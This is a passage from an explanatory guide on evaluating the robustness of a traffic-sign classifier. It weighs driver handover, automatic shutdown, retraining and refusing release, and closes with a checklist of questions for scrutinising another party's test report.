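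Handing over to the driver suits a display, because the driver can read the sign. If the display goes blank for 95% of signs in fog and the classifier misreads 7.5% of the rest, the driver sees a wrong reading for about 0.4% of signs in fog, but gets almost no help there. This assumes that the signs still displayed are no harder to read than the others. For an automated car, a handover works only if the person is attentive and has enough time, which was not the case in the Arizona crash. AESIA therefore recommends an automatic shutdown if nobody responds to an alert within a safe time, which for a moving car would have to mean a controlled stop.

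Of these remedies, only retraining can improve the model itself. It takes the longest and can weaken other properties, as hardening did. It also requires new test photographs if the company used the old ones to decide what to change.

Refusing release is right when the remaining errors could cause serious harm and no restriction would prevent them. But it is not always the safest choice, because customers keep using the existing product, which may be less robust. For example, the company's current product has lower robust accuracy than the hardened classifier.

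The company decides to postpone release and test the hardened classifier with a display that goes blank in fog. It replaces the fog claim with a new, dated claim about how reliably the display goes blank. It also records that the classifier does not meet the poisoning claim, instead of presenting the voting system's result as the classifier's.

### Questions for reading someone else's report

- Is the tested model the version on sale, with the same precision and surrounding software?
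- Did one version pass all the claims?
- Who set the thresholds, and when?
- How many tests and repeats did the developer run, and does the report include them all?
- What did the testers exclude, and did they know the results at the time?
- Which attacks failed, and how much access and time did the attackers have?
- Who chose the tests, who paid for them, and could the assessor publish a failure?
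- What has changed since the test date, and which event would trigger the next test?
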